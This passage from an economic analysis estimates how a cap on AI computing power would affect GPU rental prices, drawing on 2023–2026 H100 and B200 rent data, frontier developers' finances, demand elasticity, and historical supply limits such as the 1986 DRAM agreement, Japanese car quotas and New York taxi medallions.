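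Even if the average return is that high, demand could still have ordinary sensitivity to price, because many uses may be worth barely more than they cost. Suppose a company splits its AI use equally among five tasks, which return 1.2, 1.5, 3, 10 and 20 times their cost, an average of about 7. If the price doubles, the first two tasks no longer cover their cost, so the company cuts its use by 40 percent, an elasticity of about 0.7.

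Renters could not all pay $106 an hour, because renting 53 million H100-equivalents for a year at that price would cost about $49 trillion, over two-fifths of world output. Saved time is also worth the worker's full wage only if the employer can use it. Sacra notes that the accounting firm PwC reportedly shortened an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but a process can finish sooner and still take nearly as many hours of paid work.

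### Comparing the limits

**Highest affordable rent, as a multiple of an assumed $2.50 an hour**

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, research continues | 1.3 | Token prices do not change |
| Half of Anthropic's reserves, spent over two years | 2.2 | Revenue covers existing commitments |
| Anthropic's revenue, research stops | 3.8 | A third of computing serves customers |
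| Programmers' wages | 42 | Each request saves three minutes |

A rich developer could probably pay two to four times today's rent for a year or two without raising token prices. To pay more than that, it would have to charge customers more for AI services or find investors willing to finance larger losses. The wage estimate shows that some customers could pay much more, but only for their most valuable uses.

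The highest of these limits would set the market price only if supply were very small. Suppose five groups each want 20 GPUs and would pay at most $3, $4, $6, $10 and $100 an hour. If 80 GPUs are available, the $3 group goes without, and the price settles between $3 and $4. If 40 are available, it settles between $6 and $10. The group willing to pay $100 pays at most $10 as long as there are enough GPUs for a second group. The price depends on the marginal buyer, the one that would be next to give up its GPUs if the price rose.

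Even a frontier developer with plenty of cash can be a marginal buyer, because some of its uses for chips are worth less to it than others. The same company may run a training project that it would continue at $20 an hour, a paid coding service that is worthwhile up to $9, and a speculative experiment that it would cancel at $3. If rents rise to $3, it cancels the experiment and keeps the other two.

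### Who would drop out first

Students, academics and hobbyists would probably be among the first to cut back, because many have fixed budgets. Some may lose access before the price rises, since SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that some large GPU clouds had stopped renting out single servers, which usually hold eight GPUs.

Developers would also cut the compute used for free chatbots early on. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on inference that did not serve paying users. But free users bring in some income through the advertisements OpenAI has begun testing in ChatGPT, and some later subscribe, so OpenAI would be more likely to give them smaller models and tighter limits than to cut them off.

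Cheap bulk work such as machine translation and casual image and video generation would also shrink. SemiAnalysis identified images and video as a major source of new demand in early 2026. An advertising agency that replaces a film shoot with a generated video could afford much higher prices, but someone making clips for fun probably could not.

When their rental contracts ended, small AI companies would face the same rents as Anthropic without its cash, and many could not raise their own prices if larger competitors held theirs down. Companies that earned enough from each GPU-hour would survive, but those whose customers could easily use a smaller model would have to switch to one or close.

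Many paying subscribers could stay through a large rise in rents, even though each pays little. Sacra reports that Anthropic has about 40 million customers who each bring in less than $100,000 a year and together provide 26 percent of its revenue. They pay an average of about $230 a year, or $19 a month. If serving them takes 19 cents of each dollar, as the one-third split implies, tripling rents would add about $8 to the cost of serving a $20 subscription. Some people would cancel if the price rose to $28, but many would not. Heavy users would cost much more to serve and would face tighter limits.

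Business users with expensive, urgent work would be among the last to leave as prices rose. Some customers already pay Anthropic five times as much per output token for Fable 5.1 ($50 per million) as they would for the less capable Sonnet 5.5 ($10 per million). About 11,900 larger customers provide 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Even these customers would drop their least valuable tasks, and some could move work to smaller models.

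### Dependence on investors' money

OpenAI's revenue covered only 38 percent of its costs in 2025. Without investors to fund the difference, it would have had to give up much of its computing, however valuable its leaders thought the research was. Anthropic depends less on new money. It has raised about $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. But it made an operating profit in only one of the past seven quarters, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent.

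Anthropic's future income is also much less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The company has contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 1.5 percent of the $895.4 billion it has agreed to spend on computing and infrastructure through 2045. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. If one of them moved to another developer, Anthropic would have less money to bid for computing, but the other developer would need more computing to serve that customer.

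A cap could change how much investors are willing to provide. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter rate. If a cap let Anthropic only double its computing by then, it would need 2.5 to 3.3 times as much revenue from each GPU-hour. Investors who expected scarcity to raise token prices that far might keep funding Anthropic, but others would conclude that it could no longer earn enough to justify its valuation.

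PitchBook also estimated that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent if its gross margin dropped below 35 percent. If Anthropic could not raise its prices, a 16 percent rise in the cost of serving customers would cut the margin from PitchBook's estimate of 44 percent to about 35 percent. The 44 percent estimate fits poorly with the filing, and PitchBook was much less alarming in a later note. There it suggested that the valuation could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if Anthropic spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up.

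If investors did withdraw, developers would probably cut research first, and rents could fall even with a cap in force. Suppose frontier developers use 40 percent of the world's computing power, half of it for research. Halving that research would reduce total demand by 10 percent and, at an elasticity of 0.7, lower rents by about 14 percent. Stopping it altogether would lower rents by about 27 percent.

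## What happened to rental prices in the shortages of 2023 and 2026

AI computing power has been scarce twice since 2023, and rental prices from those shortages are the closest available evidence of how a capped market would behave. Both times, customers who needed chips immediately paid far more than those who signed long contracts. But chip output was growing quickly throughout, and no law limited it worldwide.

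### From the 2023 peak to the low of October 2025

Nvidia began selling the H100 in late 2022, around when ChatGPT's release led many companies to start training and running large language models. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest public price history. In the first half of 2023, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour, usually with a quarter due in advance. The firm's composite index, which combines many providers' prices and gives extra weight to hyperscalers, was $6.62 in the second half of 2023.

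**H100 rental price per GPU-hour, from SemiAnalysis**

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract (middle half of prices) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
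| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The peak of nearly $8 that Barkr reports for early 2024 was therefore a price for customers in a hurry. Most rental business is done under contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis, so a typical H100 probably rented for closer to $3, and the $8 figure overstates what the shortage cost most renters.

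Used H100s have kept much of their late-2023 peak value of about $40,000. Hashrate Index's 2026 *Announcement* of a new hardware price index gives a median asking price of $30,750 per GPU for refurbished H100 servers and $40,555 for new ones. Each figure is the price of a complete eight-GPU server divided by eight, so it includes some other parts.

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. The composite index fell faster, by about 35 percent a year from late 2023, because the premium for immediate access also shrank. The index went from 2.2 times the one-year price in late 2023 to 1.7 times in October 2025.

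Growing supply was the main reason. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. Cloud companies had spare chips and competed for customers. They also expected Blackwell chips to make H100s less valuable, so they preferred to rent H100s out cheaply right away rather than leave them idle. Tunguz (2026) calculated from Ornn's index that by November 2025 a B200 rented for only 28 cents an hour more than an H200, although the B200 does arithmetic more than twice as fast.

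### The rise of 2026

H100 rents rose instead of collapsing as expected. Demand for older chips held up in late 2025. Coding agents and image and video generators then used far more computing power, and Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. At the same time, more expensive memory raised server prices, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled purchases. By March 2026 the midpoint of the one-year H100 price had risen 38 percent in five months to $2.35, still 23 percent below its early 2023 level.

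SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February. Yet the composite index was $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March, so it did not reflect the shortage.

The spot price of newer chips moved much further. Ornn's index for the B200 more than quadrupled between early March and early November.

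**Ornn's rental prices per GPU-hour, 2026**

| Date | B200 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | – |
| Late April | $4.95 | $3.15 |
| 30 May | $6.11 | – |
| September | $6.75 | $4.56 |
| November high | $9.95 | $7.77 |
| 23 November | $9.07 | $6.53 |

The H200 figure for April is the B200 price minus the $1.80 gap that Tunguz reported. The November highs are worked back from the percentage falls reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news story reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026). Ornn's September reading for the H100 was $3.28.

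Prices rose unevenly. The B200's rental price eased in June after reaching a record $6.11, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would pass that level again, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By 8 November it was 63 percent above that record, so traders with current data and money at stake had badly misjudged the following five months.

Cloud companies raised their prices in steps over the same period. Nebius, a specialist cloud, raised its on-demand prices by an average of 29 percent in May and its prices for interruptible capacity by 51 percent. It then held its first auction of Blackwell capacity, where customers paid 15 percent more than its previous highest price. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 percent in July, as reported by 龙 in *AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲！算力租赁价格大涨，短期合同溢价显著*.

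A price list that circulated online showed a second increase at Nebius from 1 October. Hourly prices rose from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100, from $4.50 to $5.40 for the H200, from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the B300. *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, by 赵, reports these figures and repeats an analyst's account that some customers had reserved capacity for the first half of 2028. The auction is the most informative of these events because Nebius had already raised its posted prices and still had more demand than chips, so some buyers would have paid more than those prices.

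### How long buyers expected the shortage to last

Comparing rental contracts of different lengths shows how companies expect rents to change, which a spot price cannot. The price a company accepts for a two-year contract depends on the rents it expects in both years.

Silicon Data found that B200 spot rents rose 28 percent from May to November 2026, while one-year contract prices rose 22 percent and two-year contract prices 14 percent, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If one-year and two-year contracts both cost $100 per unit of capacity per year in May, a one-year contract cost $122 in November and a two-year contract cost 2 × $114, or $228, which leaves $106 for the second year. On that assumption, buyers were paying 22 percent more for the first year but only about 6 percent more for the second. If the May prices already assumed that rents would fall 16 percent a year,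 the second-year increase is about 4 percent.

Buyers seem to have expected the shortage to last about a year. If they expected a cap to be permanent, two-year prices should rise at least as much as one-year prices. The estimate is rough because, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) notes, the comparison gives no exact dates for its two readings, and a few days' difference could matter in a market this volatile.

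In April, by contrast, long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand capacity on Silicon Data's forward curve, which shows the prices buyers expect to pay in future. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed this to companies so anxious to secure chips that they would pay more than the current rate. Under a lasting cap, prices might be more like April's than November's.

The gap between short and long contracts had become very wide by October. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data-centre companies' annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, IREN's three-year contracts just over $20 million, and a group of five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

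SemiAnalysis describes large clusters as having about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, $40 million is about $9.50 per GPU-hour, and the five-year contracts come to between $2.30 and $4.45. The conversion is approximate because companies do not all measure megawatts the same way. Some of the difference may also reflect when each contract began, since a customer that signed before the 2026 rise would have a lower price whatever the contract's length. Even so, a customer willing to commit for five years could pay less than half as much as one that wanted chips for a few months.

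### The price cuts of November

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its hourly price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent, from $15.00–15.50 to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below Ornn's current price.

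Several other outlets carried the story, including 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but they relied on the same client report, so they do not corroborate it. Ornn's index is independent evidence that prices fell. By 23 November the B200 price was 9 percent below its high of two weeks earlier, and the H200 price was 16 percent below its own. The B300 price had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, from about $14.30 to $10.87.

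November's price falls were smaller than the headlines suggest, undoing only a few weeks or months of increases. SpaceX's cut removed the extra charge for small orders, bringing small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for bulk orders. The lowest of the new prices, $10, was still above Ornn's $9.07 for a B200. SpaceX's $5 asking price for an H200 was also above Ornn's September price of $4.56.

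Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He wrote that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters, which suit large training runs, were getting much more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but both accounts can be true. If SpaceX rents out nine GPUs in large clusters for every one in a small cluster, and the large-cluster price rises from $10 to $11 while the small-cluster price falls from $15 to $11, the average rises from $10.50 to $11.

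Anthropic's decision is hard to interpret because a developer would give up old chips if it were short of money or customers, but also if it were about to move its work to newer chips. Anthropic's large spending commitments for the coming year make it unlikely that the company is cutting back overall. SpaceX plans to install large numbers of new Nvidia chips in 2027 and mostly rents on short terms, so it had reason to fill its existing clusters early.

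Other sellers were also under pressure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In early December, brokers told the publication that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Some companies had evidently reserved more than they could use because they feared being unable to get chips later.

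An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 50,000 of them are roughly 0.1 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power. But in the spring SemiAnalysis had struggled to find 64 Hopper chips to rent. Changes that are small relative to the total stock can raise or lower the price of the few chips available at any moment.

### Why the price indexes disagree

In early December, published prices for a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, a difference of 35 percent. Such gaps need not mean that any index is wrong. Suppose that on one day

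- a specialist cloud rents out 800 B200s for a year at $6 an hour;
- a marketplace rents out 100 by the hour at $9;
- a hyperscaler lists them at $14 and finds no new customers.

An index of all completed rentals, weighted by the number of chips, gives $6.33. An index of spot rentals gives $9, and a simple average of the three prices gives $9.67.

Listed prices can differ from transaction prices for months. SemiAnalysis found that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Compute Desk found that listed rates for the B200 and B300 were within a few percent of each other, although buyers and sellers in large private deals valued the two chips differently. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*, an announcement by one of Ornn's investors, describes Ornn's index as using completed trades instead of listed prices. SemiAnalysis's composite index uses data from clouds, marketplaces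 and price-comparison firms, plus a survey of contract prices for the H100.

How an index averages prices also matters. In the SemiAnalysis composite, each provider contributes at most one price an hour, however many chips it rents out, and hyperscalers' prices get more weight than those of specialist clouds. The index excludes sudden jumps that look implausible. If a provider's price is missing, the index uses its last one for a limited time. These rules protect the index against errors, but they could also delay its response to a genuine spike, especially when a provider sells out and takes down its listing.

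Two indexes of completed rentals can still differ. EconoTimes reported that an H100 index covering only specialist clouds stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6 percent in 30 days, so it was about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's H100 price was then around $3.28, or 25 percent higher. The lower index gives more weight to large rentals, which are usually discounted, and this probably explains part of the gap.

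Indexes also differ on how much prices have risen. Silicon Data's index of B200 spot rents rose 28 percent from May to November, while Ornn's price on 23 November was 48 percent above even its highest price in May. A forecast that a cap would double B200 rents could therefore be right on one index and wrong on another.

The market has no agreed reference price that would settle such disputes, as CF Benchmarks (2026) noted in July when it introduced another H100 index. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract series is the best available for comparing prices over several years, because it follows a fixed product and draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Ornn's index is more useful for tracking week-to-week changes, though it probably overstates what large customers pay.

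### Memory, credit and new models

Some of the 2026 increase came from costs unrelated to a limit on accelerators. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Servers became so expensive that some data-centre projects no longer looked profitable.

Higher borrowing costs work the same way. Suppose a chip and its share of the networking cost $60,000, and the chip lasts five years and is rented for 7,446 hours a year. At 7 percent interest, the owner has to earn $1.97 an hour to repay the purchase price. At 12 percent, that rises to $2.24, or 14 percent more. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) names rising borrowing costs as one reason AI is becoming more expensive to provide. Some projects may be unable to borrow at any rate. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu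 loan* warns that if lenders keep demanding a hyperscaler's guarantee, lending will stop once the hyperscalers can guarantee no more.

Costs of this kind could explain rent increases of perhaps 10 to 40 percent, but not a fourfold rise in the B200's spot price. They also affect existing chips only indirectly. When memory prices go up, the owner of an H100 bought in 2023 can charge more because fewer new chips arrive to compete with it, not because the owner has to pay more for the chip.

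New AI models may also have raised prices. Tunguz found that every major release between September 2025 and April 2026 came before or alongside a jump in the B200's price. GPT-5.5, for instance, could handle longer texts and needed the extra memory of Blackwell chips. The link is plausible, but the evidence is weak because developers released models so often that almost any price jump would have fallen close to a release.

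All of this makes it harder to say how much of the increase was due to the chip shortage itself. Under a cap, memory might become cheaper, and borrowing costs could move either way. New models would keep causing sudden rises in demand unless governments also limited training.

### Why the price increase does not reveal the elasticity

SemiAnalysis described demand for tokens in early 2026 as "relatively inelastic (for now)", based on its estimate that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. Returns that high would let rents rise a long way before customers cut back. The sharp rise in rents does not confirm that demand was inelastic, even though customers still took every available chip. They would have done the same if they were quite sensitive to price and demand had grown faster.

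The price rule makes this precise. Between two dates, with each change expressed as a multiple,

growth in demand = growth in supply × (growth in rent)^ε

where growth in demand means the increase in the number of GPU-hours that buyers would have wanted if rents had stayed the same. From October 2025 to March 2026, the one-year H100 rent grew 1.38-fold. If the world's computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, supply grew about 1.49-fold over those five months. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, demand growth and ε.

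**Demand growth that would explain the rise in H100 rents, October 2025 to March 2026**

| Elasticity (ε) | Growth in demand at constant rents |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.61-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.87-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.19-fold |

Every row fits the data equally well. Choosing between them would require knowing how many GPU-hours people would have rented in March if the price had stayed at $1.70, which nobody observed. The near-tripling of Anthropic's revenue isn't enough to identify the right row, because Anthropic is only one buyer and its revenue also depends on what it charges for tokens and how many it can produce per GPU-hour.

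Spot prices are even less informative, because the same rise can reflect a minor or a severe shortage, depending on how much of the market is open to spot buyers. Ornn's B200 price rose 2.14-fold in six weeks that spring. With an elasticity of 0.5, that implies spot buyers could get 32 percent fewer chips than they would have rented at the old price. This shortfall is only 3.2 percent of the total stock if spot buyers normally get a tenth of all chips and contract customers do not react, but 32 percent if all customers share it.

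Measuring the elasticity would require a change in supply unrelated to demand, such as an earthquake that closed a factory. Comparing the resulting rent increase with the lost output would show how readily buyers cut back. The jump in server prices in January 2026 came close, since it led some operators to abandon purchases. But demand for AI was rising steeply in the same weeks, and rising AI demand had also helped make memory expensive. Anthropic's release of 50,000 H200s added to the supply available to others, but Anthropic may have released them because its own demand for such chips had fallen.

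The two shortages therefore cannot narrow the range of 0.4 to 1.2 for ε, but they do rule out extremely high values. If small price increases drove many buyers away, rents could not have risen 38 percent under year-long contracts without leaving chips idle, unless demand had grown enormously. At an elasticity of 5, for example, demand at constant rents would have had to grow 7.5-fold in five months.

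### How a lasting cap would differ

Supply was growing in both shortages, so rental prices rose less than they would have if output had been held down. In the first half of 2026, data-centre capacity in the main markets reached a record 10.9 gigawatts, yet vacancy fell to 1.4 percent (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). The new capacity filled as it opened, and without it the same customers would have competed for less.

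The price rule gives a rough idea of how much the supply of new chips matters. If demand had grown as it did between October 2025 and March 2026 but only half as many new chips had arrived, the stock would have grown 1.24-fold instead of 1.49-fold. With an elasticity of 0.7, the one-year H100 rent would then have risen about 78 percent instead of 38 percent. With no new chips, the rent would have reached 2.4 times its October level. These increases would be larger at the lower elasticities that are realistic for the first few months.

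Growing supply also ended the first shortage. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell by about a fifth each year from 2023 to 2025 while new and better chips kept arriving. A tight cap on computing power would slow the arrival of such chips, which would greatly weaken the main force that lowered prices after 2023. That shortage is therefore a poor guide to how long high rental prices would last under a treaty.

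The November contract prices suggest that buyers thought the 2026 shortage would ease within about a year, and many could wait, use smaller models for a while or pay a temporary premium. If they expected no relief, they would bid more for long contracts, which would raise rents, but they would also put more effort into using fewer chips, which would lower them.

AI users have not yet had to react to a shortage. Phillips reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sharply lowered token prices. Token use surged, while growth in spending on AI slowed sharply. Developers and their investors absorbed the higher rents, so the 2026 shortage is evidence of how much those companies would bid, but not of how users respond when AI becomes more expensive.

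The shortages may exaggerate the effect of a cap in one respect. Cloud companies bought hardware early because they expected prices to rise, and AI start-ups reserved servers they turned out not to need. This made chips scarcer and pushed spot prices above what actual use would have supported. A cap would probably set off a similar rush when governments announced it. Once companies knew how many chips they could get each year, some of the reserved chips would return to the market, as they did in November 2026, and spot prices could fall while the cap was still in force.

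## Price rises in other markets where output was held down

Accelerator supply grew quickly during both recent shortages, so neither shows what happens to prices when output stays short for years. Four cases from other markets are more similar to a lasting cap. Governments restricted the supply of memory chips in the 1980s, Japanese cars in the United States, and New York taxis, and factory capacity limited the supply of memory chips in 2025 and 2026. Where a government set the limit, the price depended less on how much the limit initially cut supply than on how far demand later grew beyond it.

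### Memory chips after 1986

By 1986 Japanese companies made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the chips used as computers' working memory. Prices had collapsed in 1985, and the United States accused the Japanese companies of selling below cost. Under an agreement signed in September 1986, the US government set a floor price for each company. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to raise prices by restricting supply, and in February 1987 it asked manufacturers to cut output by 10 percent. MITI could not legally enforce these requests, though it could delay export licences (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics in the Semiconductor Industry*). Some companies cut much further. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba held its output of one-megabit chips, then the newest, 50 percent below its plan for 1987.

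The price of the older 256-kilobit memory chip rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Memory prices normally fell steeply. If this one had fallen 30 percent a year, it would have reached $1.08, so the actual price was 3.2 times that baseline.

Buyers without contracts seem to have paid far more. Tedium (2016) reports the same chip rose from $2.95 at the start of 1988 to $12.45 and stayed there for nearly a year. The two price histories probably cover different customers, as spot and contract rents do for GPUs. In Garfinkel's *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs* (1988), the head of the memory maker Micron says computer companies with long-term suppliers never had a shortage.

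A 10 percent cut in output cannot explain these prices by itself. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rule predicts a 23 percent increase. A 59 percent increase would require an elasticity of 0.23, and the fourfold increase Tedium reports would require 0.07. Irwin attributes the price rises to a surge in demand for computers and to the production cuts, which by 1988 had also held back investment in factories. A new factory took a year or more to start production (Flamm 1993, *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*), so manufacturers could not respond quickly when demand recovered.

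Floor prices also applied to EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but EPROM prices did not jump. American companies still made many EPROMs, so Japanese producers had much less power over the price.

Total memory output was growing even while prices soared. MITI's production forecasts worked more like orders, according to Tech Monitor. In one set, apparently for early 1988, output of 256-kilobit chips was to fall about 2 percent over two quarters while output of one-megabit chips doubled. A one-megabit chip holds four times as much, so total memory capacity would have grown about 35 percent over those six months. Manufacturers preferred to make the newer chip, which left the older one especially scarce.

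The shortage ended when demand for personal computers weakened. By late 1989 one-megabit chips sold for $9.70 in the United States, down from around $24 the summer before, and Tech Monitor reported that Japanese manufacturers were planning to cut output again. A Toshiba executive had predicted in 1988 that the shortage would last three more years. High prices had also led Samsung and other South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover, to enter the market sooner. The two governments dropped the floor prices in 1991.

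### Japanese cars after 1981

Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, about 140,000 (8 percent) fewer than before. The limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007).

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1999) estimated the tax on each Japanese car that would have had the same effect on prices as the limit. The table uses their results as reproduced in Rysman (2009), *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*. The table's import figures include utility vehicles and cars sent to Puerto Rico, which had separate allowances.

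**Japanese car imports and the estimated effect of the limit on prices**

| Year | Imports above or below the limit | Equivalent tax per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +813 | About zero |
| 1983 | +19,194 | About zero |
| 1984 | +15,250 | $403 |
| 1985 | +99,407 | $361 |
| 1986 | +12,707 | $675 |
| 1987 | −128,617 | $1,558 |
| 1988 | −390,696 | $1,490 |
| 1990 | −594,172 | $1,063 |

The limit had little effect at first because a recession and very high interest rates had reduced demand for cars. Even with normal demand, the price rule would predict only a small increase, because buyers could choose among many other cars and demand for Japanese ones was therefore probably elastic. With an elasticity of 2, an 8 percent shortfall raises the price by about 4 percent, or $300 on a $7,500 car. An increase that small is hard to distinguish from zero in these estimates.

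Oddly, the estimated effect was largest from 1987 onwards, after imports had fallen below the limit. Exporters may have learned to keep prices high without it. The yen also nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese cars more expensive to sell in America. Berry and his co-authors found that exchange rates hardly affected costs, a result they called "somewhat surprising", so some of the effect they attributed to the limit may have come from the yen. For 1983 and 1984, Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, put the limit's cost to the economy at more than $1,000 per imported car. This measure differs from a price increase, but it is hard to reconcile with a price effect of zero to $403.

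The limit stopped mattering as Japanese companies opened factories in the United States, whose output did not count towards it.

### Why quotas favour better and dearer products

Japanese companies also responded by sending larger, more powerful and better-equipped cars. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, explains that a limit on the number of cars adds roughly the same dollar premium to each one, so better cars become cheaper relative to basic ones and more buyers choose them. If a basic car costs $5,000 and a better one $8,000, the better car costs 60 percent more. A $1,000 premium raises the prices to $6,000 and $9,000, and the difference falls to 50 percent.

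*Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74* found that the quality of imported steel also rose under American import limits, by 7.4 percent, mostly in the first year.

The effect could be much stronger for accelerators, because the premium could exceed the cost of making the chip. Suppose a small chip costs $30,000 to make and a large one costs $70,000 but does twice as much work. Without a cap, the small chip is cheaper per unit of computing power, at $30,000 compared with $35,000. If a cap on the number of chips adds $100,000 to the price of each, the small chip costs $130,000 per unit and the large one $85,000. Buyers would switch to large chips, so the average price of a chip would rise much more than the price of computing power. A cap on computing power that added $100,000 per unit would add $200,000 to the price of the large chip, and the small chip would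 remain slightly cheaper per unit.

### New York taxi medallions

A medallion is the licence that allows a yellow cab to pick up passengers on New York's streets. The system dates from 1937, and the city had issued only 13,587 medallions by 2017, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?*. Nobody knows how many cabs would have operated without the limit. The city also sets taxi fares, so scarcity raised the price of medallions instead of the price of a ride.

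A taxi medallion cost about $200,000 in 2002, after several years of fairly stable prices, and more than $1 million at its peak around 2014, according to Donnelly. The price rose by about 14 percent a year over that period, while the number of medallions hardly changed.

Much of this increase came from expectations and easy credit. A medallion never wears out, so if its income grows at a steady rate,

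value = yearly income / (discount rate − growth rate)

A taxi medallion that earns $30,000 a year is worth $300,000 at a 10 percent discount rate if buyers expect no growth in that income, and $1 million if they expect it to grow 7 percent a year. Its price can therefore more than triple without any change in current income. A *New York Times* investigation by Rosenthal found that industry leaders had artificially raised prices and steered drivers into huge loans. Many lenders told the newspaper that prices would have collapsed even without competition from ride-hailing.

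Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft did not need medallions. Medallion prices had fallen 17 percent from their peak by November 2014, according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014). The Brooklyn Eagle (2025) reports that they had fallen to around $600,000 by 2016, and that monthly taxi rides had dropped 26 percent in three years. One medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017. By then yellow cabs, whose number the city limited, provided less than half of all trips by taxi and ride-hailing car.

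Accelerators could not become overvalued in quite this way, because a chip that works for five to eight years cannot earn income from growth decades away. If governments let companies trade permanent quotas for manufacturing chips, those quotas would behave much more like medallions and could become overvalued in the same way.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory manufacturers could not expand output fast enough in 2026 to meet demand from AI data centres, although no law limited them. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4 percent. The average price had therefore risen about 4.5-fold. Some of the increase reflects a shift towards more expensive products, but contract prices for two common types of memory had already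 risen about as much by early 2026.

Estimating an elasticity from these figures requires an assumption about how fast demand would have grown at constant prices. Suppose AI accounted for 40 percent of memory use in 2025 and its demand would have grown 2.6-fold, in line with AI computing capacity, while other demand stayed flat. Total demand would then have grown 1.64-fold, and the price rule implies an elasticity of 0.3. If AI demand would instead have grown fourfold, the implied elasticity is 0.5. Neither figure is a measurement, but both fall within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that seems realistic for the first months of an accelerator cap.

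Makers of phones and personal computers lost memory supply to data centres. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, describes memory manufacturers moving their most advanced production to server memory and cutting back on older types, while smartphone production shrank. Han (2026), in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*, reports that the shortage started with premium memory and had spread to almost every type by June.

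Long contracts protected some buyers at others' expense. 蘇 reports that agreed price ranges kept some server memory prices from rising as fast as the market average. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50 percent over the following two to three quarters. World output was not shrinking nearly that fast, so the figure probably describes the supply left for customers without long contracts.

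Cloud companies kept buying memory even as it took up much of their budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that memory's share of their capital spending will rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. Those figures imply that their other capital spending would fall by about 9 percent. The companies will probably respond more to price once memory takes up most of the budget.

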